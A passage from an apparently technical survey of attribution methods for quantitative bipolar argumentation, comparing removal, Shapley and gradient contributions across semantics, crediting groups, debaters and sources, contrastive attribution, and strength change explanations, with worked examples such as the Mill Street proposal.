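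The counterexamples that show Shapley values violating counterfactuality under the two Euler-based semantics involve differences below 0.0001. They prove that an attribution can have the wrong sign, but not that such errors are common or large.

### Why no method can satisfy everything

The Mill Street example is enough to prove that the quantitative forms conflict under DF-QuAD. Quantitative counterfactuality requires the contribution of *b* to be −0.375, while quantitative local faithfulness requires it to be −0.25. Under either principle, the contributions of *b* and *c* add up to −0.5, but quantitative contribution existence requires them to add up to −0.375. So no function can satisfy more than one of the three principles.

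One might hope to keep at least the signs. Take again the graph in which *e* supports *b*, *c* and *d*, all of which start at 0, while *b* supports the topic and *c* and *d* attack it. The topic starts at 0.5. If *e* has strength $x$, then *b*, *c* and *d* each finish at $x$, and DF-QuAD gives

$$g(a)=(1-x)^2-(1-x)=-x(1-x),\qquad \sigma(a)=0.5-0.5\,x(1-x).$$

Deleting *e* returns the topic to 0.5, so the removal contribution of *e* is $-0.5\,x(1-x)$. Its gradient is $x-0.5$, and its Shapley contribution is $-x(3-2x)/12$.

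| Strength of *e* | Verdict | Removal | Gradient | Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.42 | −0.08 | −0.3 | −0.043 |
| 0.5 | 0.375 | −0.125 | 0 | −0.083 |
| 0.8 | 0.42 | −0.08 | +0.3 | −0.093 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | −0.083 |

At $x=0.8$, the topic would score higher without *e*, so counterfactuality requires a negative contribution. Under local faithfulness, a negative contribution means that strengthening *e* slightly lowers the topic's score, but here it raises the score, so no number satisfies both principles. The same conflict occurs at $x=0.5$, the value Kampik and colleagues use, because the topic's score is lowest there and changing $x$ in either direction raises it.

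Both principles describe *e* correctly. The topic's score would rise if *e* were removed, and it would also rise if someone found more evidence for *e*. Removal measures the first effect and the gradient measures the second. A single signed number cannot describe both, so an auditor who reported only that *e* "counts against" the topic would leave out the effect of strengthening *e*.

Under DF-QuAD, contribution existence also conflicts with both counterfactuality and local faithfulness. When there are two full-strength attackers, those two principles each require both contributions to be 0, which contribution existence forbids. Any two of the three principles are therefore incompatible under DF-QuAD, even in their plain forms. Under QE, contribution existence and local faithfulness are compatible, since the gradient satisfies both.

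### Expectations that fail almost everywhere

Kampik and colleagues also considered *strong faithfulness*, which extends local faithfulness from small changes to every possible initial strength. A negative contribution would mean that any increase in the argument's initial strength lowers the verdict and any decrease raises it, and a contribution of 0 would mean that no change has any effect. All four methods violate this principle under all five semantics, and the example with *e* shows why. If *e* has an initial strength of 0.2, raising it to 0.5 lowers the verdict, raising it to 0.8 leaves the verdict unchanged, and raising it to 1 increases the verdict. No single score could summarize these effects, and Kampik and colleagues conclude that the principle is too strict for graphs in general.

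They think it may be reasonable where effects are monotonic, meaning that the topic's strength either never rises or never falls as an argument's initial strength goes from 0 to 1. They conjecture that the gradient satisfies strong faithfulness under all five semantics in graphs where every effect is monotonic. As stated, this is false for QE, where an attacker that starts at 0 has a gradient of 0 but could still lower the topic's strength if its own were raised. It is also false for DF-QuAD. If a topic starts at 1 with a supporter of strength 0.5 and an attacker of strength 0.3, the topic stays at 1 and the attacker's gradient is 0, but raising the attacker to 0.8 lowers the topic to 0.7.

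The more useful half of the conjecture is true and easy to prove. If the effect is monotonic and the slope is negative at the argument's present strength, a slight increase in strength lowers the verdict, and further increases never raise it again. Every higher strength therefore gives a lower verdict, and by the same reasoning every lower strength gives a higher one. So in such graphs a nonzero gradient reliably indicates the direction of any change, however large, but a gradient of 0 does not.

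An auditor can often tell from the graph that an argument's effect is monotonic. Kampik and colleagues speculate that it is if the argument's routes to the topic all contain an even number of attacks, so that it works only for the topic, or all contain an odd number, so that it works only against it. This follows from how all five semantics work. More support never weakens an argument and more attack never strengthens it, so when the routes are all even or all odd, the strength of every argument along them changes in a fixed direction. Deleting an argument has an effect in the same direction as weakening it, in every subgraph. None of the four methods can therefore give a positive number to an argument that works only against the topic. One method may return 0 where another does not, but two methods can return opposite signs, as with *e*, only if the argument has both even and odd routes.

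*Proximity* is the expectation that nearer arguments count for more. If every path from $x$ to the topic passes through $y$, the contribution of $y$ should be at least as large in magnitude as that of $x$. Kampik and colleagues left this out of their main list because they found counterexamples for every combination of method and semantics except the gradient under Euler-based top, which they leave open. Removal violates proximity because a strong rebuttal can weaken an objection so much that deleting the objection hardly matters, while deleting the rebuttal would restore the objection to full force. In Kampik and colleagues' QE example, the nearer argument gets 0.0012 and the more distant one 0.0037.

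Support can produce the same result with other methods. Suppose the claim about lost trade started at 0.1 and the claim that customers arrive by car at 0.9. Under DF-QuAD, the gradients would be −0.05 for lost trade and −0.45 for the customers, and the intrinsic contributions would be −0.05 and −0.405. Both methods seem right here, since the objection gets almost all its strength from the evidence supporting it. Proximity is a poor principle for disputes where the evidence is several steps from the conclusion.

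Kampik and colleagues conjecture that Shapley contributions respect proximity when every path from $x$ to the topic consists only of supports. The conjecture is true. If a coalition $S$ contains neither $x$ nor $y$, adding $x$ does not change the topic's strength, because $x$ can reach the topic only through $y$. Adding $y$ cannot lower the topic's strength, because $y$ reaches the topic only through supports. $y$'s Shapley contribution minus $x$'s is a weighted average of $v(S\cup\{y\})-v(S\cup\{x\})$ over all such $S$, so it cannot be negative. Neither contribution can be negative either, so $y$'s is also at least as large as $x$'s in magnitude. The same reasoning applies on Mill Street, where both arguments count against the proposal.

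### Principles for graphs with attacks only

Al Anaissy and colleagues carried out a similar study for graphs that contain only attacks. Every argument in these graphs starts at full strength, so a score below 1 is always due to attacks. Their measures apply to sets of arguments as well as single ones, and the graphs can contain cycles.

The first is the revised deletion measure described earlier, which removes the attacks on a set of arguments before measuring the effect of deleting the set. The revision also handles an argument that attacks itself, which scores 0.618 under the h-categorizer. The original measure gave such an argument an impact of 0 on itself, although nothing else could have lowered its score. The revised measure gives −0.382.

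The second measure starts from each attack's Shapley share of the loss to its immediate target. To find a distant argument's impact on a target, it multiplies the shares along each path between them, adds the products for paths with an even number of attacks, and subtracts those for paths with an odd number. The impact of a set is the sum of its members' impacts. The Shapley calculation covers only the direct attackers of one argument at a time, so Al Anaissy and colleagues argue that it takes less computation than averaging over all subgraphs. The reduction is greatest when no argument has many attackers.

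They tested both measures against nine principles under four semantics: the h-categorizer, the counting semantics, a max-based semantics where only the strongest attacker counts, and a card-based one where the number of attackers takes priority.

| Principle | What it requires | Deletion measure | Shapley-based measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymity | Renaming arguments changes no impact | all four | all four |
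| Independence | Adding an unconnected graph changes no impact | all but counting | all but counting |
| Balanced impact | The impacts of a set and of one further argument add up to their joint impact | none | all four |
| Void impact | The empty set has no impact | all four | all four |
| Directionality | A new attack on an argument with no path to the target changes no impact | all but counting | all but counting |
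| Minimization | Members of a set with no path to the target can be dropped | all four | all four |
| Zero impact | An argument with no path to the target has no impact | all four | all four |
| Symmetry | If two targets have interchangeable positions, matching sets have equal impact on them | all four | all four |
| Existence | If the target scores below 1, some set has a nonzero impact on it | all four | all four, with one gap |

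Under the counting semantics, existence has been proved only when at least two arguments share the highest number of attackers, though it is conjectured to hold generally. The failures under this semantics come from the semantics itself, whose scores can change when someone adds an unrelated argument.

Balanced impact is the only property that separates the two measures. The Shapley-based measure satisfies it by definition, because it computes a set's impact by adding the impacts of its members. This makes explanations simpler but, as noted earlier, rules out accrual, so whether it is an advantage depends on the dispute. Existence is easier to satisfy here than contribution existence was, because a set of arguments can satisfy it even when no single argument does. For example, under the max-based semantics, each of two equal attackers has a deletion impact of 0, but the pair has a nonzero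 impact.

Their example is a city council debate about whether to allow diesel cars in the centre. One councillor calls for a ban to reduce pollution, arguing that health and climate justify the cost. Another replies that artisans cannot afford new vehicles, electric cars lack charging stations, and the city should not spend more during a financial crisis. A third proposes aid for artisans and more charging stations. Under the h-categorizer, the topic scores 0.69 after losing 0.309 to the call for a ban. Each of the two arguments attacking that call contributes 0.276 to the call's own loss. The objection about artisans therefore has a Shapley-based impact of 0.276 × 0.309, or 0.085, on the topic.

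The deletion measure gives the three councillors impacts of −0.5, +0.25 and −0.08 respectively, and the Shapley-based measure gives −0.32, +0.2 and −0.065. The two measures agree on signs and order. But −0.5 is more than the topic lost, because the deletion measure disregards the replies to the ban. The Shapley-based impacts add up to −0.185, which is less than the topic lost. Al Anaissy and colleagues offer a rescaled version whose total matches the loss, though dividing by a negative total reverses the signs. None of their nine principles rules out either mismatch, so satisfying all nine is weaker evidence for a measure than one might expect from so many principles.

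### The choice of semantics

The semantics affects more than which principles hold. It also changes how much more one argument seems to matter than another. On Mill Street, with every initial strength at 0.5, the contribution of *b* divided by that of *c* is:

| Semantics | Verdict | Removal | Shapley | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DF-QuAD | 0.125 | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| QE | 0.368 | 4.1 | 7.2 | 2.5 |
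| Squared DF-QuAD | 0.3 | 6 | 11 | 3 |
| Euler-based, and Euler-based top | 0.413 | 7.5 | 14 | 5 |

The removal ratio rises because the semantics differ in how much *c* can raise *b*. Under DF-QuAD, *c* raises *b* from 0.5 to 0.75, but under the Euler-based semantics only to 0.589. In a line of two contributors, the Shapley ratio is twice the removal ratio minus 1, so any difference in the removal ratio between semantics doubles in the Shapley ratio.

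Changing the semantics can matter as much as changing the method. The ratio rises from 3 to 7.5 when removal is used with the Euler-based semantics instead of DF-QuAD, and it ranges from 1 to 5 across the three methods under DF-QuAD. A statement such as "lost trade mattered three times as much" therefore means little unless the speaker names the method and the semantics. The sign is less likely to change here, since each argument has only one route to the proposal.

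### Choosing a method

The film graph shows what to expect in a well-behaved case. These are the contributions to the film's score that Kampik and colleagues computed under DF-QuAD:

| Argument | Removal | Intrinsic removal | Shapley | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acting | 0.0514 | 0.0319 | 0.0447 | 0.176 |
| First actor | 0.0078 | 0.0078 | 0.0041 | 0.156 |
| Second actor | 0.0111 | 0.0111 | 0.0058 | 0.159 |
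| Directing | 0.0078 | 0.0078 | 0.0112 | 0.156 |
| Writing | −0.0042 | −0.0042 | −0.0081 | −0.210 |

Under all four methods, writing counts against the film and everything else counts for it. The structure of the graph guarantees this, because every argument has a single route to the film. Acting is also the largest positive influence under all four, though nothing guarantees this. Only Shapley values put directing ahead of the second actor, for the reason given earlier. Directing and the first actor are tied under both removal methods, but under Shapley values the figure for directing is nearly three times as large. Writing ranks first by magnitude under the gradient and last under removal. A website could use any of the methods to tell readers what did most for the film, but a list of the top three reasons would depend on the method.

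*Set Contribution Functions for Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation and their Principles* describes three situations that call for different functions: finding a small change that would move the verdict, measuring the effect of an argument's presence, and dividing the change in the verdict among several arguments. This suggests choosing a method by how someone will use the number. A reviewer unsure whether a claim deserves 0.5 or 0.45 needs the gradient. A judge who may strike an argument needs removal. A committee that wants to account for the whole change in a score needs Shapley values, though these are not predictions of what striking an argument would do.

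For a larger revision, such as lowering a claim from 0.9 to 0.3, recomputing the verdict with the new strength is better than using any of these numbers, and it takes a single pass through the graph.

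## Attributing a verdict to groups of arguments and to debaters

People who question a verdict often want to know how several arguments together affected it, such as everything one debater said or every claim that rests on one witness. Adding up the scores of the single arguments is unreliable, because scoring by removal gives two redundant attackers 0 each and counts the effect of *c* on Mill Street twice.

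### Two arguments that hurt separately and help together

The sum can even have the wrong sign, as an example in *Set Contribution Functions for Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation and their Principles* shows. The graph has six arguments, with these strengths under QE:

| Argument | Links | Initial strength | Final strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | the topic | 0.3 | 0.39 |
| *b* | supports *a* | 0.8 | 0.95 |
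| *c* | supports *b*, attacks *e* | 0.1 | 0.61 |
| *d* | supports *b*, *c* and *e* | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| *e* | attacks *a* | 0.45 | 0.57 |
| *f* | supports *b*, *c* and *e* | 0.6 | 0.60 |

To four decimals, the topic's final strength is 0.3875. Deleting *d* would raise it to 0.4000 and deleting *f* would raise it to 0.3985, so their removal contributions are −0.0125 and −0.0110. But deleting both would lower it to 0.3789, so the pair's contribution is +0.0086.

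The reversal happens because *b* has little room to rise once *d* or *f* has been added. Whichever is added first strengthens *b*, which supports the topic, more than twice as much as *e*, which attacks it. This brings *b* close to 0.9, so the second argument raises *b* by only about 0.06 but raises *e* by about 0.09. Each argument therefore helps the topic if it is added first and harms it if it is added second. Removal measures only the second case, because it deletes one argument while the other is still there.

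These differences are tiny, but they can be larger. The same graph shows a reversal under all five semantics if the initial strengths are chosen to suit each one. With the strengths given for DF-QuAD, *d* and *f* each contribute −0.002 but together contribute +0.085. A judge who removed both arguments because each seemed to count against the topic would expect the verdict to rise slightly, but it would fall from 0.58 to 0.50.

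This can also happen with Shapley values. Under QE, with *d* and *f* both at 0.7, *c* at 0.2 and *e* at 0.6, *d* and *f* each have a Shapley contribution of −0.0022, but the pair treated as a single player has a contribution of +0.0017.

### Four scores for a group

*Set Contribution Functions for Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation and their Principles* extends the four earlier methods to any group $X$ of arguments that does not include the topic. If $X$ has only one member, each extended method gives the same score as the original.

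- *Removal* deletes the whole group at once: $\sigma_G(a)-\sigma_{G\setminus X}(a)$.
- *Intrinsic removal* first cuts every link that enters the group from outside, but keeps the links between its members. It then subtracts the topic's strength without the group, as before.
- *Shapley over a partition* sorts all the contributors into groups, with each argument in exactly one group, and applies the Shapley formula with the groups as players.
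- *Maximum gradient* is the largest gradient of any member: $\max_{x\in X}\partial\sigma(a)/\partial\tau(x)$.

If the two Mill Street arguments form one group, the first three scores are all −0.375 under DF-QuAD, which equals the change in the proposal. Removal no longer counts the effect of *c* twice, because it takes out *b* and *c* together.

The maximum gradient is more narrowly useful, for identifying the member whose increase in initial strength would raise the topic's strength fastest. It can be badly misleading as a measure of a group's influence, because if every member counts against the topic, the largest gradient is the one nearest 0. Under QE the Mill Street gradients are −0.260 and −0.104, so the group's score is −0.104, which belongs to the less influential argument. Adding an argument with no path to the proposal would change the score to 0. The minimum would suit someone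 who wanted to lower the topic's strength, and the largest absolute value would suit someone who wanted to test how stable it is.

An example from peer review shows why someone might group arguments. The topic is the recommendation to accept a scientific paper, which starts at 0.5. Under DF-QuAD, favourable comments on novelty and appropriateness and unfavourable ones on impact and comparison with earlier work bring its score to 0.495. Novelty and impact are rather subjective, so a meta-reviewer might ask what the score would be without them. It would drop to 0.45, so the pair's removal contribution is +0.045. Removed individually, novelty contributes +0.120 and impact −0.075. The pair's Shapley contribution is similar to its removal contribution, at 0.048. Its maximum gradient is 0.2, which is the gradient of novelty.

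In this case, the pair's removal and Shapley contributions each equal the sum of its members' corresponding contributions, because novelty supports the topic, impact attacks it, and DF-QuAD combines supporters and attackers in separate products. If both arguments were on the same side, their effects would overlap, so the contributions would not add up this way.

### Which principles hold for groups

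Several of the earlier principles carry over directly, with groups in place of single arguments. Four others are new or weaker:

- *Weak quantitative contribution existence.* For at least one way of sorting the contributors into groups, the scores add up to the change in the verdict. The full principle requires this for every way of sorting them.
- *Consistency.* If two groups both have contributions of 0 or less, so does their union, and likewise for contributions of 0 or more.
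- *Monotonicity.* Adding arguments to a group never lowers its contribution.
- *Symmetry.* If the topic's direct attackers and supporters have matching final strengths, the group containing all of them has a contribution of 0.

In the results below, the Shapley column treats the group as one player and every other argument as a separate player. This is the default when nobody has specified a partition.

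| Principle | Removal | Intrinsic removal | Shapley | Maximum gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution existence | all five | all five | all five | QE, Euler-based |
| Quantitative contribution existence | none | none | none | none |
| Weak quantitative contribution existence | all five | all five | all five | none |
| Directionality | all five | all five | all five | all five |
| Counterfactuality (both forms) | all five | none | none | none |
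| Consistency | none | none | none | all five |
| Monotonicity | none | none | none | all five |
| Symmetry | all five | none | none | QE |

Contribution existence is easier to satisfy for groups than for single arguments, because the group of all arguments with a path to the topic always accounts for the whole change. The same group makes the weak adding-up principle almost trivial. Putting every contributor into one group gives that group a score equal to the change, but doesn't show how to divide it. The study acknowledges that the principle in this form can no longer distinguish between methods.

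The Shapley column fails the full adding-up principle because its players change with the group being scored. When we score one group, we treat it as a single player and each argument outside it as a separate player. When we score the next group, the arguments in the first group become separate players. The two scores come from different games, so they need not add up. The scores always add up if we fix the partition in advance and use it for every group.

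Only the maximum gradient satisfies consistency and monotonicity, because it does not account for how arguments combine. When two groups are merged, the new maximum is the larger of the two original maxima, so its sign always matches one of theirs. Violating monotonicity is hardly a fault in the other methods, because a supporter's contribution ought to fall when we group it with an attacker.

Consistency is a more reasonable expectation, and its failure matters more. *Set Contribution Functions for Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation and their Principles* speculates that it might hold in graphs where each argument always affects the topic in the same direction. In such graphs, it holds for removal contributions if all the arguments in both groups push the same way, since deleting them one by one keeps moving the verdict in one direction. It can fail when the groups mix supporters and attackers.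 Suppose two debaters each bring a supporter of strength 1 and an attacker of strength 0.5 against a topic that starts at 0.5. Under DF-QuAD the topic finishes at 0.625. Removing one debater would raise it to 0.75, because the other's supporter is still at full strength and one attacker has gone. Removing both would leave it at 0.5. Each debater therefore has a removal contribution of −0.125, but together they have +0.125. If each debater is treated as one player, their Shapley contributions are +0.0625 each.

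The Shapley-based measure of Al Anaissy and colleagues scores a group by adding up its members' scores, and no measure that does this can show such a reversal between separate groups.

Intrinsic removal violates symmetry because cutting the links into the group can upset the balance those links created. Shapley values violate it because the average includes subgraphs in which the two sides are unequal.

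### Gaining credit by repetition

Grouping is most useful when one side makes the same point several times. Suppose two debaters oppose a proposal that starts at 0.5, and each brings one attacker of strength 1. Under DF-QuAD the proposal falls to 0, and each attacker has a Shapley contribution of −0.25. The first debater then repeats their own attack in other words, and whoever builds the graph enters the repetition as a third attacker of strength 1.

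The verdict is still 0, but the credit changes. Whichever attacker comes first in a random order causes the whole fall of 0.5, and each of the three is equally likely to come first, so each is credited with −1/6. The first debater's total grows in magnitude to −1/3 and the second's shrinks to −1/6, though neither has said anything new. With nine copies, the first debater would have −0.45 and the second −0.05.

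Treating each debater as one player solves this. Only two orders remain, and each debater causes the whole fall in one of them, so both get −0.25 again, however many copies there are. The partition has to be the same for both scores. Under the default version, the first debater would get −1/4 and the second −1/6, which sum to −5/12 instead of −1/2. Repetition doesn't affect removal by debater either, but only because that method always gives both debaters 0.

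The remedy depends on knowing who the debaters are. If an ally repeats the attack and counts as a separate player, the pair's combined attribution is again −1/3. The remedy also requires each argument to belong to one debater, which is awkward when two debaters make the same point and the graph contains it only once.

Repetition is harder to correct when it changes the verdict. Suppose each attacker has strength 0.5. One attack from each of the two debaters lowers the proposal's strength to 0.125, and each debater contributes −0.1875. If the first debater's attack appears twice, the proposal's strength falls to 0.0625. Treating each debater as one player then gives contributions of −0.281 and −0.156, close to the −0.292 and −0.146 that come from scoring every argument separately. Grouping cannot undo this because the semantics has already counted the repetition as further evidence, so duplicates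 have to be merged before strengths are computed.

Someone must therefore decide which arguments are duplicates. Two shopkeepers who both predict lost trade may be reporting separate experience, or one may be repeating the other. The second argument should strengthen the objection only if their experience is separate. The graph contains only two attackers and their strengths, so any contribution function gives the same result in both cases.

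### Crediting speakers

In *Assessing the Impact of Agents in Weighted Bipolar Argumentation Frameworks*, Himeur, Yun and colleagues label every argument with the agent who first stated it. To measure an agent's impact, they take the absolute value of the removal contribution of each of the agent's arguments, then combine these values using the mean, median, sum, product or maximum. For the product, they add 1 to each value, multiply the results, and subtract 1.

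They test these measures under DF-QuAD and the Euler-based semantics against five principles, which concern only how the measures rank agents. Names must not affect the ranking, and an agent without arguments must never outrank one that has some. Adding an unconnected argument, an unconnected graph or a link that cannot affect the topic must not change the ranking. The sum, product and maximum satisfy all five principles. The mean and median fail two because an irrelevant argument lowers an agent's average, so an agent could hide its influence by adding irrelevant arguments.

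Their opening example has three systems in a smart home arguing about whether to turn on the heater. The topic starts at 0.5, and six other arguments bear on it:

- The temperature sensor supports it (0.6), because 18 degrees is undesirable.
- The general knowledge system attacks it (0.3), because low temperatures are acceptable at night. It supports that attack (0.8) with the fact that the residents are asleep, and disputes the sensor's reading (0.1).
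- The user preference system attacks the claim about night temperatures (0.4), because the resident is sensitive to cold, and supports the sensor's argument (0.5) with the resident's past settings.

Himeur and colleagues ask which system will be decisive. Under DF-QuAD the topic finishes at 0.59, and the answer depends on the measure:

| System | Removal of all its arguments | Shapley, one player per system | Sum of absolute removals | Largest absolute removal |
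|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature sensor | +0.38 | +0.34 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| General knowledge | −0.31 | −0.37 | 0.51 | 0.29 |
| User preference | +0.25 | +0.12 | 0.25 | 0.14 |

The sum puts the general knowledge system well ahead, but much of its 0.51 is double counted. The argument that the residents are asleep affects the heater only through the claim about night temperatures, so its effect of 0.20 is already included in that claim's 0.29. Deleting all the system's arguments together changes the verdict by only 0.31. Shapley values also put this system first, but for a better reason, which is that it would have lowered the verdict on the topic by 0.43 if nobody had answered it. The absolute values do not show that the system was on the losing side.

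The ranking of speakers also depends on the semantics, so the choice of semantics can determine whom an official names as the most influential. In a second example, with ten arguments and three agents, one agent has the most impact under the Euler-based semantics, whichever of the five ways of combining is used, and a different agent has the most under DF-QuAD. The cause is a jump in DF-QuAD that Amgoud and Ben-Naim criticized. One strong supporter lifts an argument from 0.10 to 0.991 under DF-QuAD, but only to 0.22 under the Euler-based semantics. The argument's author has a summed impact of 0.95 under DF-QuAD and 0.04 under the Euler-based semantics.

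### Crediting sources

Sources can also be arguments themselves. Yin, Potyka and Toni (2024), in *Applying Attribution Explanations in Truth-Discovery Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Frameworks*, study a graph for judging which sources to trust about an exhibition. It has 11 sources, six claims about the exhibition's year, place and theme, and 32 links. A source and its claim support each other, and contradictory claims attack each other, so the graph has many cycles. Sources start at 0.5 and claims at 0. The team computes strengths under QE by updating them repeatedly, and in this case they converge.

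The topic is the claim, made by four sources, that the theme was art. Under removal, one of these sources scores 0.084 and the other three score 0.067 each. No other argument scores above 0.007. The first source scores higher because it also claims that the year was 1962, and one other source backs that claim. Believing the date makes the first source more credible, so it lends more support to the claim about the theme. A reader might easily miss this link because the two claims concern different subjects.

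The team also estimated Shapley contributions from 1,000 samples. The same four sources lead, with 0.285 for the first and between 0.256 and 0.259 for the others. The ranking is plausible, but the sizes are not, because all the estimates add up to 1.06 and a claim that starts at 0 cannot rise by more than 1. Sampling error is unlikely to explain the excess, since the estimates for the three sources in identical positions differ by only 0.003.

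The sampling procedure is a likelier cause. The team took it from *Explaining Arguments' Strength*, where it appeared to treat every coalition as equally likely in the fraud case. A simplified calculation supports this. If the graph contains only the claim and its four direct sources, the claim's strength is 0.21 with one source, 0.62 with two, 0.81 with three and 0.89 with four. Each source's Shapley contribution would be a quarter of 0.89, or 0.22. Averaging over equally likely coalitions gives 0.26, which is close to the published figures. The estimates for the 32 links also add up to 1.06.

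The simplified graph also shows how much it matters whether sources are independent. If three of the four had copied the first, an auditor could treat all four as one player and give them joint credit for the claim. The claim's strength would still be 0.89, although one source alone would have brought it only to 0.21.

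## Explaining why one answer scored higher, and what would change the result

A judge often has to choose between two answers, but the attributions described so far explain only one score at a time. The arguments that raised the winner's score most may have raised the loser's just as much, so listing them may not explain why the winner scored higher. Philosophers and psychologists have long argued that people who ask "why P?" usually mean "why P and not Q?", where Q is a particular alternative.

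### Attributing the gap between two topics

In September 2026, Yin and colleagues proposed contrastive attribution, which explains the gap between two topic arguments $a_1$ and $a_2$. It takes any contribution function and subtracts:

$$\Delta_{1,2}(x)=\mathrm{Ctrb}_{a_1}(x)-\mathrm{Ctrb}_{a_2}(x).$$

A positive number means that $x$ favours $a_1$ over $a_2$. This can happen because $x$ supports $a_1$ more strongly than $a_2$, attacks $a_1$ less strongly than $a_2$, or supports $a_1$ and attacks $a_2$.

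Their opening example is a graph that classifies an animal as a zebra, a horse or a tiger. All arguments start at 0.5. Having stripes and eating plants both support "zebra". Eating plants also supports "horse", which stripes attack. Under DF-QuAD, "zebra" finishes at 0.875 and "horse" at 0.5. The Shapley contributions work out as follows:

| Feature | To "zebra" | To "horse" | Zebra over horse |
|---|---|---|---|
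| Stripes | +0.1875 | −0.25 | +0.4375 |
| Eats plants | +0.1875 | +0.25 | −0.0625 |

The two features contribute equally to "zebra", but the contrast correctly singles out the stripes. The minus sign for eating plants means that it helps "horse" more than "zebra", because its support for "zebra" overlaps with that of the stripes. It is still evidence for a zebra. Without this feature, "zebra" would score 0.75 and "horse" 0.25, and the gap would widen from 0.375 to 0.5.

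### Why subtraction

Subtraction may seem the obvious choice, but other rules are possible. Yin and colleagues prove that it is the only rule that computes the contrast from the two separate contributions and meets three requirements:

- *Antisymmetry.* Swapping the two topics reverses the sign.
- *Calibration.* If $x$ contributes nothing to $a_2$, the contrast equals its contribution to $a_1$.
- *Additivity.* For any third topic $o$, the contrast between $a_1$ and $a_2$ is the contrast between $a_1$ and $o$ plus the contrast between $o$ and $a_2$.

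The proof adds to the graph an argument $o$ that has no links. Nothing can contribute to $o$, and its presence changes no other contribution. The three requirements then give

$$\Delta_{1,2}(x)=\Delta_{1,o}(x)+\Delta_{o,2}(x)=\Delta_{1,o}(x)-\Delta_{2,o}(x)=\mathrm{Ctrb}_{a_1}(x)-\mathrm{Ctrb}_{a_2}(x).$$

The first step uses additivity, the second antisymmetry and the third calibration.

Additivity excludes some rules that antisymmetry and calibration allow. For example, a rule could report only the contribution with the larger magnitude, reverse its sign if it belongs to $a_2$, and give 0 if the two contributions are equal. This rule satisfies antisymmetry and calibration, but its results for three topics need not be consistent with one another. Additivity seems a fair requirement, because someone comparing three treatments would reasonably want the advantage of the first over the third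 to equal the advantage of the first over the second plus that of the second over the third.

Additivity also saves computation. Twenty treatments form 190 pairs, but the paper's algorithm calculates contrasts for only 19 of them and gets the rest by addition. Calculating each treatment's contributions once and subtracting one treatment's from another's would work just as well.

### When the two topics affect each other

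Competing answers often attack each other, which complicates the Shapley version. Each topic is then a player in the other's game and takes some of the credit or blame, but the contrast covers only the remaining arguments. To recover the full change in the gap, Yin and colleagues add a term for the two topics:

$$\sum_{x\neq a_1,a_2}\Delta_{1,2}(x)+\bigl[\mathrm{Ctrb}_{a_1}(a_2)-\mathrm{Ctrb}_{a_2}(a_1)\bigr]=\bigl[\sigma(a_1)-\sigma(a_2)\bigr]-\bigl[\tau(a_1)-\tau(a_2)\bigr].$$

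They illustrate this with a medical graph in which symptoms affect three diagnoses, the diagnoses affect three treatments, and the treatments attack each other. Every argument starts at 0.5. Under QE, antiviral therapy scores 0.3564, antibiotic therapy 0.2368 and bronchodilator therapy 0.1479. The first two differ by 0.1196, and the other arguments account for 0.1123 of that. The rest, apart from rounding, comes from the first two treatments' effects on each other. The antibiotic contributes −0.0705 to the antiviral and the antiviral contributes −0.0779 to the antibiotic, a difference of 0.0074.

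Another option would be to keep both treatments in every coalition and divide the gap itself. The two treatments start equal and attack each other, so their gap is 0 when no other arguments are present, and the shares would add up to 0.1196 without a correction. The uniqueness proof does not cover this method, because the method does not start from two separate contributions.

The contrast changes which arguments look important. Asthma counts against both treatments by similar amounts, so its contrast is close to 0. A raised white blood cell count hardly affects the antiviral but strongly supports the antibiotic, so it has the largest negative contrast of any symptom. A positive PCR test has the largest positive contrast. A patient who asked why the doctor didn't choose an antibiotic would learn more from these figures than from the antiviral's contributions alone. However, the graph is simplified,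 and no clinician has validated it.

### A classifier with a planted bias

The second case tests whether a contrast can expose a bias. Yin and colleagues used COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants with ratings of their risk of reoffending, and kept the 5,278 defendants recorded as African-American or Caucasian. They planted a bias by changing the label of 70 per cent of the low-risk African-American defendants to medium, and of about 70 per cent of the medium-risk ones to high. A small neural network trained on the altered labels was 64.58 per cent accurate. They translated the network into an argument graph, with neurons as arguments, and calculated gradients for its eight inputs.

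For one African-American defendant whom the network rated medium-risk, race had the smallest of the eight gradients in magnitude for "medium" (−0.0175) but the largest for "medium" over "low" (0.2764). The planted labels probably explain the difference, because they moved some people into the medium group and others out of it, so the effects of race on the "medium" score could partly cancel.

The pattern held on average across 141 defendants. Race's mean rank among the eight inputs rose from 5.16 to 2.62 (1 is the most important), and its mean gradient rose in magnitude from 0.1424 to 0.4478.

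This evidence is encouraging but limited. The team chose the 141 cases because changing race alone switched the network's answer from medium to low, so this direct test had already found the bias in exactly this contrast before any attribution. They did not report how highly race ranks in cases where it makes no difference, so the rate of false alarms is unknown. They also ran no user study to test whether contrasts help people understand a result.

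### What would move the Mill Street verdict

A losing party cannot work out from shares of the credit what would have to change. Suppose the supporters of the Mill Street closure need a score of 0.25 instead of 0.125. The DF-QuAD verdict is the product $\tau(a)(1-\tau(b))(1-\tau(c))$ found earlier. If they can change only the claim about lost trade (*b*), they need $0.5\times(1-\tau(b))\times0.5=0.25$, so $\tau(b)=0$. The same calculation for the claim about how customers arrive (*c*) gives $\tau(c)=0$. Changing just one of these claims therefore raises the score to 0.25 only if that claim loses all its initial strength.

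Lowering one claim's initial strength to 0, the minimum, would not bring the proposal to 0.5. Both claims would have to start at 0. Raising the proposal's own initial strength to 1 would bring its final strength only to 0.25.

Under QE the proposal scores 0.368, so reaching a target of 0.25 means lowering the score instead. Raising *b* to 1 would lower it to exactly 0.25, but raising *c* to 1 would lower it only to 0.32. Setting *b* to 0 would raise the score to 0.481 and setting *c* to 0 would raise it to 0.4, so neither change alone can restore it to 0.5.

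### Strength change explanations

In their 2024 work on a method called CE-QArg, Yin, Potyka and Toni studied how to find initial strengths that would change a result. In the strict form of the problem, these initial strengths must give a topic argument a chosen final strength. Kampik and colleagues generalized the problem to rankings in 2026. Their strength change explanations list new initial strengths that put the topic arguments in a desired order, and the user decides in advance which arguments' initial strengths may change. A target score is a special case, in which the user adds an unlinked argument with that strength and requires the topic argument to tie with it.

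The best explanation under their definition has the smallest total change. In the Mill Street example, lowering either *b* or *c* from 0.5 to 0 brings the proposal to 0.25, with a total change of 0.5. Lowering both to 0.293 gives the same result with a total change of only 0.414. But the smaller total does not necessarily make a better explanation, since a councillor may find it easier to dispute one claim completely than to defend two precise adjustments.

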